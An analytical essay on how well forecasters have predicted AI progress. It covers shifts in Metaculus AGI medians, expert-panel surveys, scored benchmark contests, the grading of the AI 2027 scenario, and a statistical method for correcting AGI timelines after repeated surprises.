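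The panel's main advantage is that the same people can answer a question twice. In mid-2025 and spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters forecast AI's impact by 2040 on a scale where level 8 is comparable to electricity and level 9 to agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of the participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% raised it by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. In those nine months, the longest time horizons grew several-fold. Small changes are reasonable for people who expected such growth, but the averages don't show how many did.

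### Why the Metaculus date moved later

The median Metaculus forecast for "weakly general" AI moved later, from April 2027 to August 2028, during a year when benchmark scores rose quickly. This happened even though users can change their forecasts on any day, which should let the site reflect new results much faster than a survey.

Anthony (2020), a user of the site, posted the question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* in January 2020. Later copies of the page show these medians.

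| Date of copy | Median | Remaining wait | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | October 2027 | 32 months | 1,523 |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | 22 months | 1,663 |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | 20 months | 1,674 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | 24 months | about 1,700 |
| November 2025 | November 2027 | 24 months | not available |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | 25 months | about 1,800 |

The size of the delay depends on the starting point. The July 2026 median is 16 months later than the August 2025 median, which is the earliest in the table, but only ten months later than the February 2025 median.

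Better benchmark scores need not bring the date closer, because the criteria require a single system to meet four specific requirements. It must pass the kind of Turing test required for the Loebner Silver Prize, which was offered by a chatbot contest that no longer runs. It must score 90% on a set of common-sense pronoun puzzles and do as well as the top quarter of students on the SAT mathematics section, with fewer than ten SAT papers in its training data. It must also learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge within 100 hours of play.

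Language models can already handle the puzzles and the mathematics. The remaining obstacles are a test that nobody regularly holds, a limit on training data that outsiders can't check, and a video game that AI companies have little reason to care about. A record score on FrontierMath removes none of these obstacles. But the criteria were just as awkward in August 2025, so they explain the later date only if forecasters have gradually realised that nobody is trying to meet them.

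A forecast can move later just because time passes without the milestone arriving. In August 2025, Metaculus users gave the milestone a 25% chance of arriving by 9 January 2026, 50% by 19 April 2027 and 75% by 5 June 2030. Suppose they learned nothing over the following year except that it had not arrived. If the probability is spread evenly between those dates, about 36% of it fell before late July 2026 and must be removed. The new median divides the remaining 64% in half, so it falls where the old forecast reached 68%, around the middle of 2029.

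The actual median was August 2028, almost a year earlier. Waiting alone should have delayed the median by more than two years, about as much as under Davidson's rule, but it was delayed by only 16 months. On this calculation, the year's news made participating users expect weakly general AI sooner than they otherwise would have.

The users gave a 25% chance to the five months after August 2025, which seems odd. Some of that probability may have come from old forecasts that people never revisited, perhaps including dates that had already passed. If the July 2026 figure still contains such forecasts, it is too early, and the news had a smaller effect than calculated.

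A change in who was forecasting is a less convincing explanation. About 126 people joined between August 2025 and July 2026, roughly 7% of the total. If Metaculus weighted everyone equally and every newcomer put all their probability after August 2028, they would have moved the median by about six months. But Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, so a small number of active users could have had a larger effect.

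Metaculus users moved their forecasts earlier in the first half of 2025. Between February and July, the date at which their forecast reached 75% probability moved from March 2032 to May 2030, and the median date moved more than five months earlier. Sarma and colleagues report that, over a longer period, Metaculus forecasts for both weak and strong AGI have gone from about 50 years away to about five.

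### The harder question, and superintelligence

Metaculus also asks about the "first general AI system", which must pass a two-hour Turing test with images and audio and meet other conditions, including one on robotics. Its median was July 2032 in February 2025, September 2032 in a March 2026 copy by the Longterm Wiki, and October 2032 in July 2026. The median moved less than three months later over those 17 months, so the remaining wait fell from about 89 months to 75. This is roughly what we would expect if forecasters thought progress was on schedule. A median should normally move later when a year passes without the system arriving, so a stable date also means that they found the news mildly encouraging.

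Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, where people bet with play money, uses the same criteria but gives a later date. A copy of the page with only 23 traders showed an expected year of 2036. An expected year is an average over all possible dates, so a few bets on the 2080s or 2090s can pull it well past the median. The two sites may therefore disagree less than the four-year difference suggests.

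Metaculus also has conditional questions. In February 2025, its users expected a superintelligent "oracle" 20 months after weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI 42 months after it. Taken literally, these forecasts put superintelligence in April 2031 (42 months after the weak AGI median), 15 months before the site's median for the first general AI system.

This may be less absurd than it sounds, since superintelligent software might not be able to meet the robotics condition. The two questions also had different respondents, and medians do not add up exactly. Still, it is a good reason not to combine separate medians from the same site into a schedule.

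### Connecting a change to a particular result

A poll in October 2026 produced far earlier dates for AGI than any of the AI Impacts surveys. The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five. In total, about two thirds thought that AGI exists or will arrive within five years.

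Cybernews defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it did not train for. This definition doesn't require the system to do every task or every occupation, and it sets no condition on cost. The sample was also small enough that chance alone could shift these percentages by several points. The results therefore don't show that researchers abandoned 2042 or 2050 within a few months.

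The poll is more useful on whether AGI needs a new paradigm. Of the respondents, 52.4% thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough and 66% thought AGI already exists or will arrive within five years, so at least 18% must have believed both. These people agree with the sceptics about language models but don't think AGI is far away, which is close to what Scott Alexander recommends.

Even when the question stays the same, surveys are rarely run both just before and just after an important result. Many models, including o1-preview, came out in the fourteen months after October 2023, and OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, the month AI Impacts collected its answers. Between August and October 2025, the Metaculus median date moved six months further into the future. That would fit the disappointment with GPT-5, but the August copy of the forecast could date from before or after the model's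 release, and many other things happened by October.

METR published its report on Anthropic on 5 November 2026, too late for any of these surveys to reflect it. The fastest reactions came from people who already worried about AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo as saying that the "intelligence explosion" now seemed likely in 2027 after all. The magazine calls this community a small world and says many of its premises are hotly contested, so the community's alarm is a poor guide to how AI researchers in general would change their answers.

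The Forecasting Research Institute came closest to measuring opinion before and after a result, though by accident. METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its time horizon chart on 8 May, three days before the Institute's panel survey closed. The Institute could compare the AGI dates given by panelists who answered before and after that day. However, few people may have answered in the last days, and late respondents might have held different views regardless of the result. Surveying the same people again a week after a major release would avoid that problem.

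## Forecasts that have been scored

AGI has not arrived, so nobody can yet say whose dates, among those collected by surveys and forecasting platforms, are accurate. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. The best available substitute is to score forecasters on questions that resolve sooner, such as next year's benchmark results. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* suggested this in 2017, because the experts it surveyed had also given dates for many smaller milestones that they expected within ten years.

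### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI systems would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June in each of the next four years. The forecasters used Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions, and competed for $5,000 per benchmark. Two of the benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, test language models. MATH contains problems from school mathematics competitions, and MMLU contains multiple-choice questions from high-school to postgraduate level. The other two test image and video recognition.

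Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting One Year In* reported the first results, and the forecasts were poor. The forecasters had predicted 12.7% on MATH for June 2022, but the best model scored 50.3%, a level they had not expected until 2025. On MMLU they had predicted 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. Both scores were far out in the tails of the forecasters' distributions. Video recognition also improved faster than they expected, but image classifiers improved more slowly than expected at resisting deliberately misleading pictures.

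The MATH result came from Minerva, a model Google announced on the day the question closed. The previous record was about 7%. If Google had waited one more day, the forecasters would have been too optimistic instead of far too pessimistic. When a question has a fixed date, a small error in timing can cause a huge error in the score, especially if progress comes in jumps.

Hypermind's software also limited how wide a range people could give, but that doesn't explain much of the MATH error. Eli Lifland, a participant, thought the result would very probably have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good track record whose forecasters had no such limit. They forecast MATH scores for 2026, and the 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

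Steinhardt then registered his own forecasts for June 2023, and *AI Forecasting Two Years In* reports that they did much better. He slightly overestimated the MATH result, 69.6%, which fell at his 41st percentile, and underestimated the MMLU result, which fell at his 66th. Metaculus users did about as well or a little better. The Hypermind forecasters again missed badly on MMLU. Their median forecast was 72.5%, and GPT-4 scored 86.4%. Steinhardt estimated that, when they made the forecast, simply combining two published methods would already have given 74.2%.

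*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites Steinhardt's two percentiles to support the claim that forecasters "again underestimated progress". Hypermind's MMLU forecast did underestimate progress, but the MATH result fell at Steinhardt's 41st percentile, below his median, so he had slightly overestimated progress on that benchmark.

One participant in the second round skipped the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's score months before the public did. Outside forecasters are therefore partly guessing what companies have already built, and someone can be good at that without knowing much about where the technology will be in ten years.

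### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In a larger tournament in 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts made forecasts on 172 questions about threats to humanity. By 2025, the answers to 38 of the questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* analyses those forecasts. Four of the 38 questions were about AI benchmarks or competitions. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened. QuALITY is a test of understanding long texts. The last column is the experts' probability divided by the superforecasters'.

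| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Both groups underestimated AI on all four questions, the superforecasters more than the experts. Multiplying the four ratios would favour the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1, but the questions were not independent, because all four outcomes depended on language models improving quickly and two were about mathematics. The evidence for the experts' view is therefore closer to a single ratio of between 2 and 4 to 1.

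Forecasters do not always underestimate technology. In the same tournament, superforecasters and experts both expected green hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did, and they expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they actually did. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Taken individually, neither group's members beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but even the median did not clearly beat the trend rule.

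*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) describes an earlier test with more AI questions. Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions in 2019, covering periods from six months to more than six years, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023. Metaculus has separately disputed a claim that its record on yes-or-no AI questions is close to chance. In its own analysis, its forecasts for all kinds of AI questions easily beat naive guesses. Metaculus has an interest in rating itself well, but its good results in Steinhardt's contest support its conclusion.

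### The surveys for 2025 and 2026

At the end of 2024 the website AI Digest began asking people to forecast AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the forecasts of 421 people with the results. Most of the forecasters were early in their careers. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, which made the group much more bullish than the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys. Forecasters could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result.

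| Question | Latest value given to forecasters | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
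| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

The benchmark forecasts were good. Of the five median forecasts, two were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. About 81% of the 80% ranges contained the result, which is nearly perfect calibration. This is weaker evidence of good calibration than the number of ranges suggests, because all 684 concern only five results. If Cybench scores had risen a little less, or SWE-bench scores a little more, the percentage could have been quite different.

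In December 2024, o3 unexpectedly raised the best score on FrontierMath from 2% to about 25%. Forecasts made before that announcement were about 30% below the eventual result, and those made after it were about 10% above. People were right to raise their forecasts, but they raised them slightly too much. Epoch AI's analyst had made the same mistake in May 2025, when he expected a score clearly above 50% and thought even 75% was reasonable.

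The real-world forecasts were worse. Forecasters underestimated the revenue of AI companies, which was almost twice the median forecast, and overestimated the growth in public concern, which hardly rose. Some of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure. The survey gave $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, but the total at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth by a factor of 3.4, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting figure, still far below the actual $30.4 billion. Forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger from chemical, biological and nuclear misuse to "high", which it did.

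Cotra, who came third, saw the same pattern in her own answers. She had somewhat overestimated progress on benchmarks and greatly underestimated revenue, which she notes is the opposite of what people usually assume about AI forecasts.

In January 2026 the AI Futures Project invited forecasts for a second survey, covering benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up programmers. Those forecasts cannot be fully scored until the year ends. Cotra has already scored some of her separate predictions for 2026 in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). She had underestimated time horizons, and had also predicted that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal. She later decided that this second prediction had failed too, though on a closer look the case was more ambiguous. In a little over a year, she had gone from slightly overestimating benchmark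 results to underestimating AI's abilities.

### Recent forecasts by the expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel has more consistently underestimated progress. One question was about LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems from international competitions. When the benchmark appeared, *LiveCodeBench Pro* reported that the best model solved none of the hard problems without outside tools. The median expert on the panel expected a best score on those problems of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The Institute concluded from newer results, including one from GPT-5.2 soon after the survey closed, that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

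The panel also forecast when AI systems would overtake superforecasters on ForecastBench, which compares the accuracy of the two. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* recounts that a February 2026 panel report gave median dates of 2028 from superforecasters, 2030 from experts and 2033 from the public. Later that year, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI systems had probably drawn level. They had caught up in May on questions about data series, and one system had since moved ahead on questions from prediction markets, which often require judgment about one-off events.

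Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. This is a good reason to doubt that AI now forecasts as well as the best people could today. The objection matters less for scoring the panel, because the question was about the 2024 baseline. The panel's forecast has not strictly resolved, since AI has matched that baseline but not beaten it, but even 2028 now looks late.

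Benchmark results have so far come sooner than the panel expected, but company leaders have tended to predict progress too early. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* notes that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of those leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. Superintelligence has not arrived by the dates in the boldest company forecasts.

### A bet on MATH

In 2022 Matthew Barnett publicly offered to bet against people who expected AGI soon. The bet depended on a list of measurable signs of rapid progress, including a high score on MATH. After Minerva's result, he thought he had a 50% chance of winning at the 2026 deadline and a 25% chance at the 2030 deadline. He conceded in 2023.

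Barnett moved his median date for AGI earlier by only a few years, although he had badly misjudged progress on MATH, a benchmark he had chosen himself. When he finally read through the problems, he found that many were simple exercises that an ordinary calculator program could solve. The old record of 6.9% also came from a version of GPT-2, a small model by then, and nobody had trained a larger one for the test. He concluded that MATH was surprisingly easy, rather than that language models were surprisingly good at mathematics.

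Someone who had taken the other side replied that this should still have changed Barnett's view a lot. If existing models could already have scored much higher with a little more work, then they were more capable in 2021 than he had believed, and his forecast had started from the wrong place. A low first score followed by a jump could mean that the benchmark was easy, which is little evidence of how far away AGI is, or that existing models had hidden ability, which would make AGI closer.

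Barnett had also made mistakes in wording the bet, such as fixing an amount in 2022 dollars in a condition that was supposed to adjust for inflation. He came to think that a good bet on timelines is very hard to write.

### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, contained dozens of dated predictions on the way to superintelligence. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on the quantitative predictions had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule, but admitted that some of these had been easy.

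The pace of a single measure can be worked out like this:

pace = time the scenario took to reach the observed level / time it took in reality

OpenAI was worth $300 billion in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reached $500 billion by June, but OpenAI didn't reach that value until October. The increase took six months instead of two, about a third of the scenario's pace.

Dividing the scenario's waiting times by the overall pace gives new waiting times, and so new dates. In the scenario, AI takes over coding at about the start of 2027, 21 months after publication, and superintelligence follows by the end of that year, at 33 months. At 65% of the pace, the waits become 32 and 51 months, which gives December 2027 and July 2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in computing power and staff to slow, and adjusting for that slowdown moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

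The results varied widely by measure. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion. SWE-bench Verified was far behind, because the scenario had it rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 and the best real score was 74.5%. For time horizons, the pace was 0.66 measured against the group's published graph, which contained an error, and 1.04 measured against the path its model should have produced.

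The lowest grade, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up software research. According to a reply on Second Thoughts, this was mostly because the AI Futures Project had lowered its estimate of the starting point, the speedup in early 2025. The project says its original estimate was too high because it published *AI 2027* before METR released the trial in which AI slowed developers down.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the scenario had the speedup rising from 1.2x to 1.5x over a period, and the group now thinks it rose from 1.05x to 1.25x. Measured from the old starting point, the gain is 0.05 out of an expected 0.30, or 17%. Measured from the corrected one, it is 0.20 out of 0.30, or 67%. Only the 67% should be used to extrapolate, because it measures how fast reality is moving compared with the scenario, while the 17% shows how far behind it is.

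The result also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo first averaged within categories such as revenue and computing power, which gave an overall pace of 58% to 66%. Averaging the 15 individual predictions would have given 75% to 84%, but seven of them were about computing power, which had mostly kept pace with the forecast. A pace of 80% instead of 60% brings the date for automated coding forward by almost nine months, from 35 months after publication to 26.

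In August the group raised its estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%. The rise may overstate how much progress had sped up, because the group also changed what it counted. It dropped the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the bad miss on SWE-bench Verified, and graded AI's effect on research separately for public and internal models. It still counted its worst miss, a prediction about public attention to AI. One reader argued for dropping that too, since AI does not improve more slowly when the public ignores it, and doing so would have raised the estimate again. Based on a pace of 75%, Kokotajlo set his median a month earlier than the one from the group's model.

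The group graded its own work and chose the measures, the averaging method and some of the values. That is a weakness, although the average it preferred in February gave the scenario the lower grade. The grade also doesn't quite measure the forecasters' beliefs. Lifland told AXRP that Kokotajlo's median had already moved later by the time *AI 2027* came out, and that the team saw 2027 as one of the most likely years rather than the middle of its range. Progress at 65% of the scenario's pace therefore fell short of their expectations by less than it fell short of the scenario.

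### Predictions whose dates have passed

Some AGI forecasts can already be checked because the years they named have passed. In a 2012 paper, *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Both experts and laypeople most often predicted a date 15 to 25 years away. The experts disagreed widely, and their predictions looked no different from those that had already failed.

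Recent failed forecasts are easy to find. *2025 in AI predictions* gives a grade of mostly false to Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by then, but it did not. He defined AGI as an algorithm that proves theorems as well as he does.

But until AGI arrives, these records can only reveal predicted dates that were too early, not ones that are too late. Old predictions would therefore look biased towards early dates even if forecasters had erred equally in both directions. The 95 predictions are better evidence that experts had no reliable method than that current forecasts are too early.

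Broader scenarios, like benchmark contests, can reveal both kinds of error. Kokotajlo wrote one in 2021 about the years up to 2026. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander calls it remarkably accurate and lists its misses. AI beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2022 instead of 2025, and the United States restricted chip exports to China about a year and a half earlier than in the scenario. A predicted rise in AI propaganda did not happen. The early technical milestone and the missing social effect resemble the 2025 survey's results for Cybench and public concern, though revenue is a clear exception to this pattern.

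The State of AI Report, an annual review by an investor, has also graded its own predictions and found that it was wrong about timing more often than direction. In 2023 it predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion on training a single model. It marked this as a miss a year later, though the prediction subsequently came true. A forecaster can score poorly on yearly questions and still understand where the technology is going, but that understanding is little help in predicting when it will get there.

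### Whether accuracy on benchmarks carries over to AGI

The 2022 tournament is the most direct test of whether good short-range forecasters hold a particular long-range view. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of the likelihood of several catastrophes by 2100, and all the correlations were close to zero. This is weak evidence against a connection, because 38 questions, most of them not about AI, measure skill at forecasting AI very imprecisely, and the comparison could easily have missed a modest correlation. The long-range questions were also about catastrophes rather than dates for AGI.

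In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to do every task by 2030 predicted faster progress on benchmarks such as FrontierMath. Across all five benchmarks, their forecasts were about as accurate as those of people with later dates. The later group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. A year of benchmark results therefore gave no reason to prefer either group's AGI dates.

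Epoch AI also points out that someone can forecast a late date for AGI without being pessimistic about benchmarks. Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away, disagree largely about how much benchmark scores reveal about real progress. They could both forecast every benchmark score perfectly for five years and still be decades apart on AGI, so the accuracy of those forecasts cannot settle which of them is right.

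Long-range models can also fail because of an input that near-term benchmark questions don't test. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander examines a model that Cotra built for Open Philanthropy. It pointed to the 2050s, which he now considers much too late. He mainly blames its estimate of how fast algorithms improve, which Cotra took from the only study then available and which was far too low. One reader suspected that social pressure had also pushed the answer towards a respectable date, and that some other input would have changed if this one had been right. Alexander came to doubt this because the rest of the model held up fairly well. Even if he is right, someone could have predicted next year's MMLU score well without noticing the mistake.

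### Correcting for repeated surprises

A forecaster who is repeatedly surprised in the same direction is still at fault. By conservation of expected evidence, forecasters who think the next result will probably exceed their median should raise that median now. Steinhardt did this after the first round of his contest, and his next forecasts were much better. Some participants in the 2022 tournament cited his first results as a warning not to underestimate progress.

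It is harder to say how far to correct an AGI date. Suppose a forecaster predicted when AI would reach a certain level on six benchmarks, and on average it took half as long as predicted. If the forecaster's median for AGI is 20 years away, the same correction would bring it to 10 years.

That correction is too large for two reasons. The first is that the six errors may share a cause, such as one new training method that helped on all the tests. If the errors have a correlation of ρ with one another, then n of them are worth only this many independent ones:

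n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Six benchmarks with a correlation of 0.4 provide as much evidence as 6/(1 + 5 × 0.4), or 2, independent benchmarks. Even a thousand such benchmarks would provide no more evidence than 1/0.4, or 2.5, independent ones.

Two surprises could also be bad luck rather than a lasting bias. A common statistical method starts by assuming no bias and moves towards the observed bias as evidence accumulates. If luck contributes twice as much variance to a single error as lasting bias does, the forecaster should keep 2/(2 + 2), or half, of the average error. Because the errors are ratios, the method uses their logarithms, so the correction factor is 0.5 to the power of one half, or about 0.71. If the six errors had been fully independent, the share would have been 6/(6 + 2), or three quarters, and the factor about 0.59.

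The second reason is that benchmarks measure only part of the progress needed for AGI. Suppose the forecaster's 20 years consist of eight years until AI does well on every test of this kind and another 12 until it can do the full range of real work. The six surprises concern only the first eight years.

| Correction | Years until AGI |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| Halve the whole wait | 10 |
| Multiply the whole wait by 0.71 | 14 |
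| Halve only the first eight years | 16 |
| Multiply only the first eight years by 0.71 | 18 |

The most careful correction moves the date by about two years, similar to Barnett's. A forecaster who expects AGI soon after the benchmarks are met should correct proportionally more, because the second part of the forecast, from the benchmarks to AGI, is shorter. That part might also need correcting, but the evidence is thin and mixed. AI revenue grew much faster in 2025 than forecasters expected, which suggests that useful work may follow benchmark results sooner than they thought. However, AI agents still struggle with messy work, which suggests the opposite.

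Forecasters can also overcorrect. The median forecast for FrontierMath went from too low to too high after o3, and Cotra's errors changed direction between her 2025 and 2026 predictions. A forecaster who corrected heavily for being too bullish about benchmarks in 2025 would have done even worse on time horizons in 2026.

The 2022 tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he does not, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is almost no evidence about whose forecasts for later years to trust.
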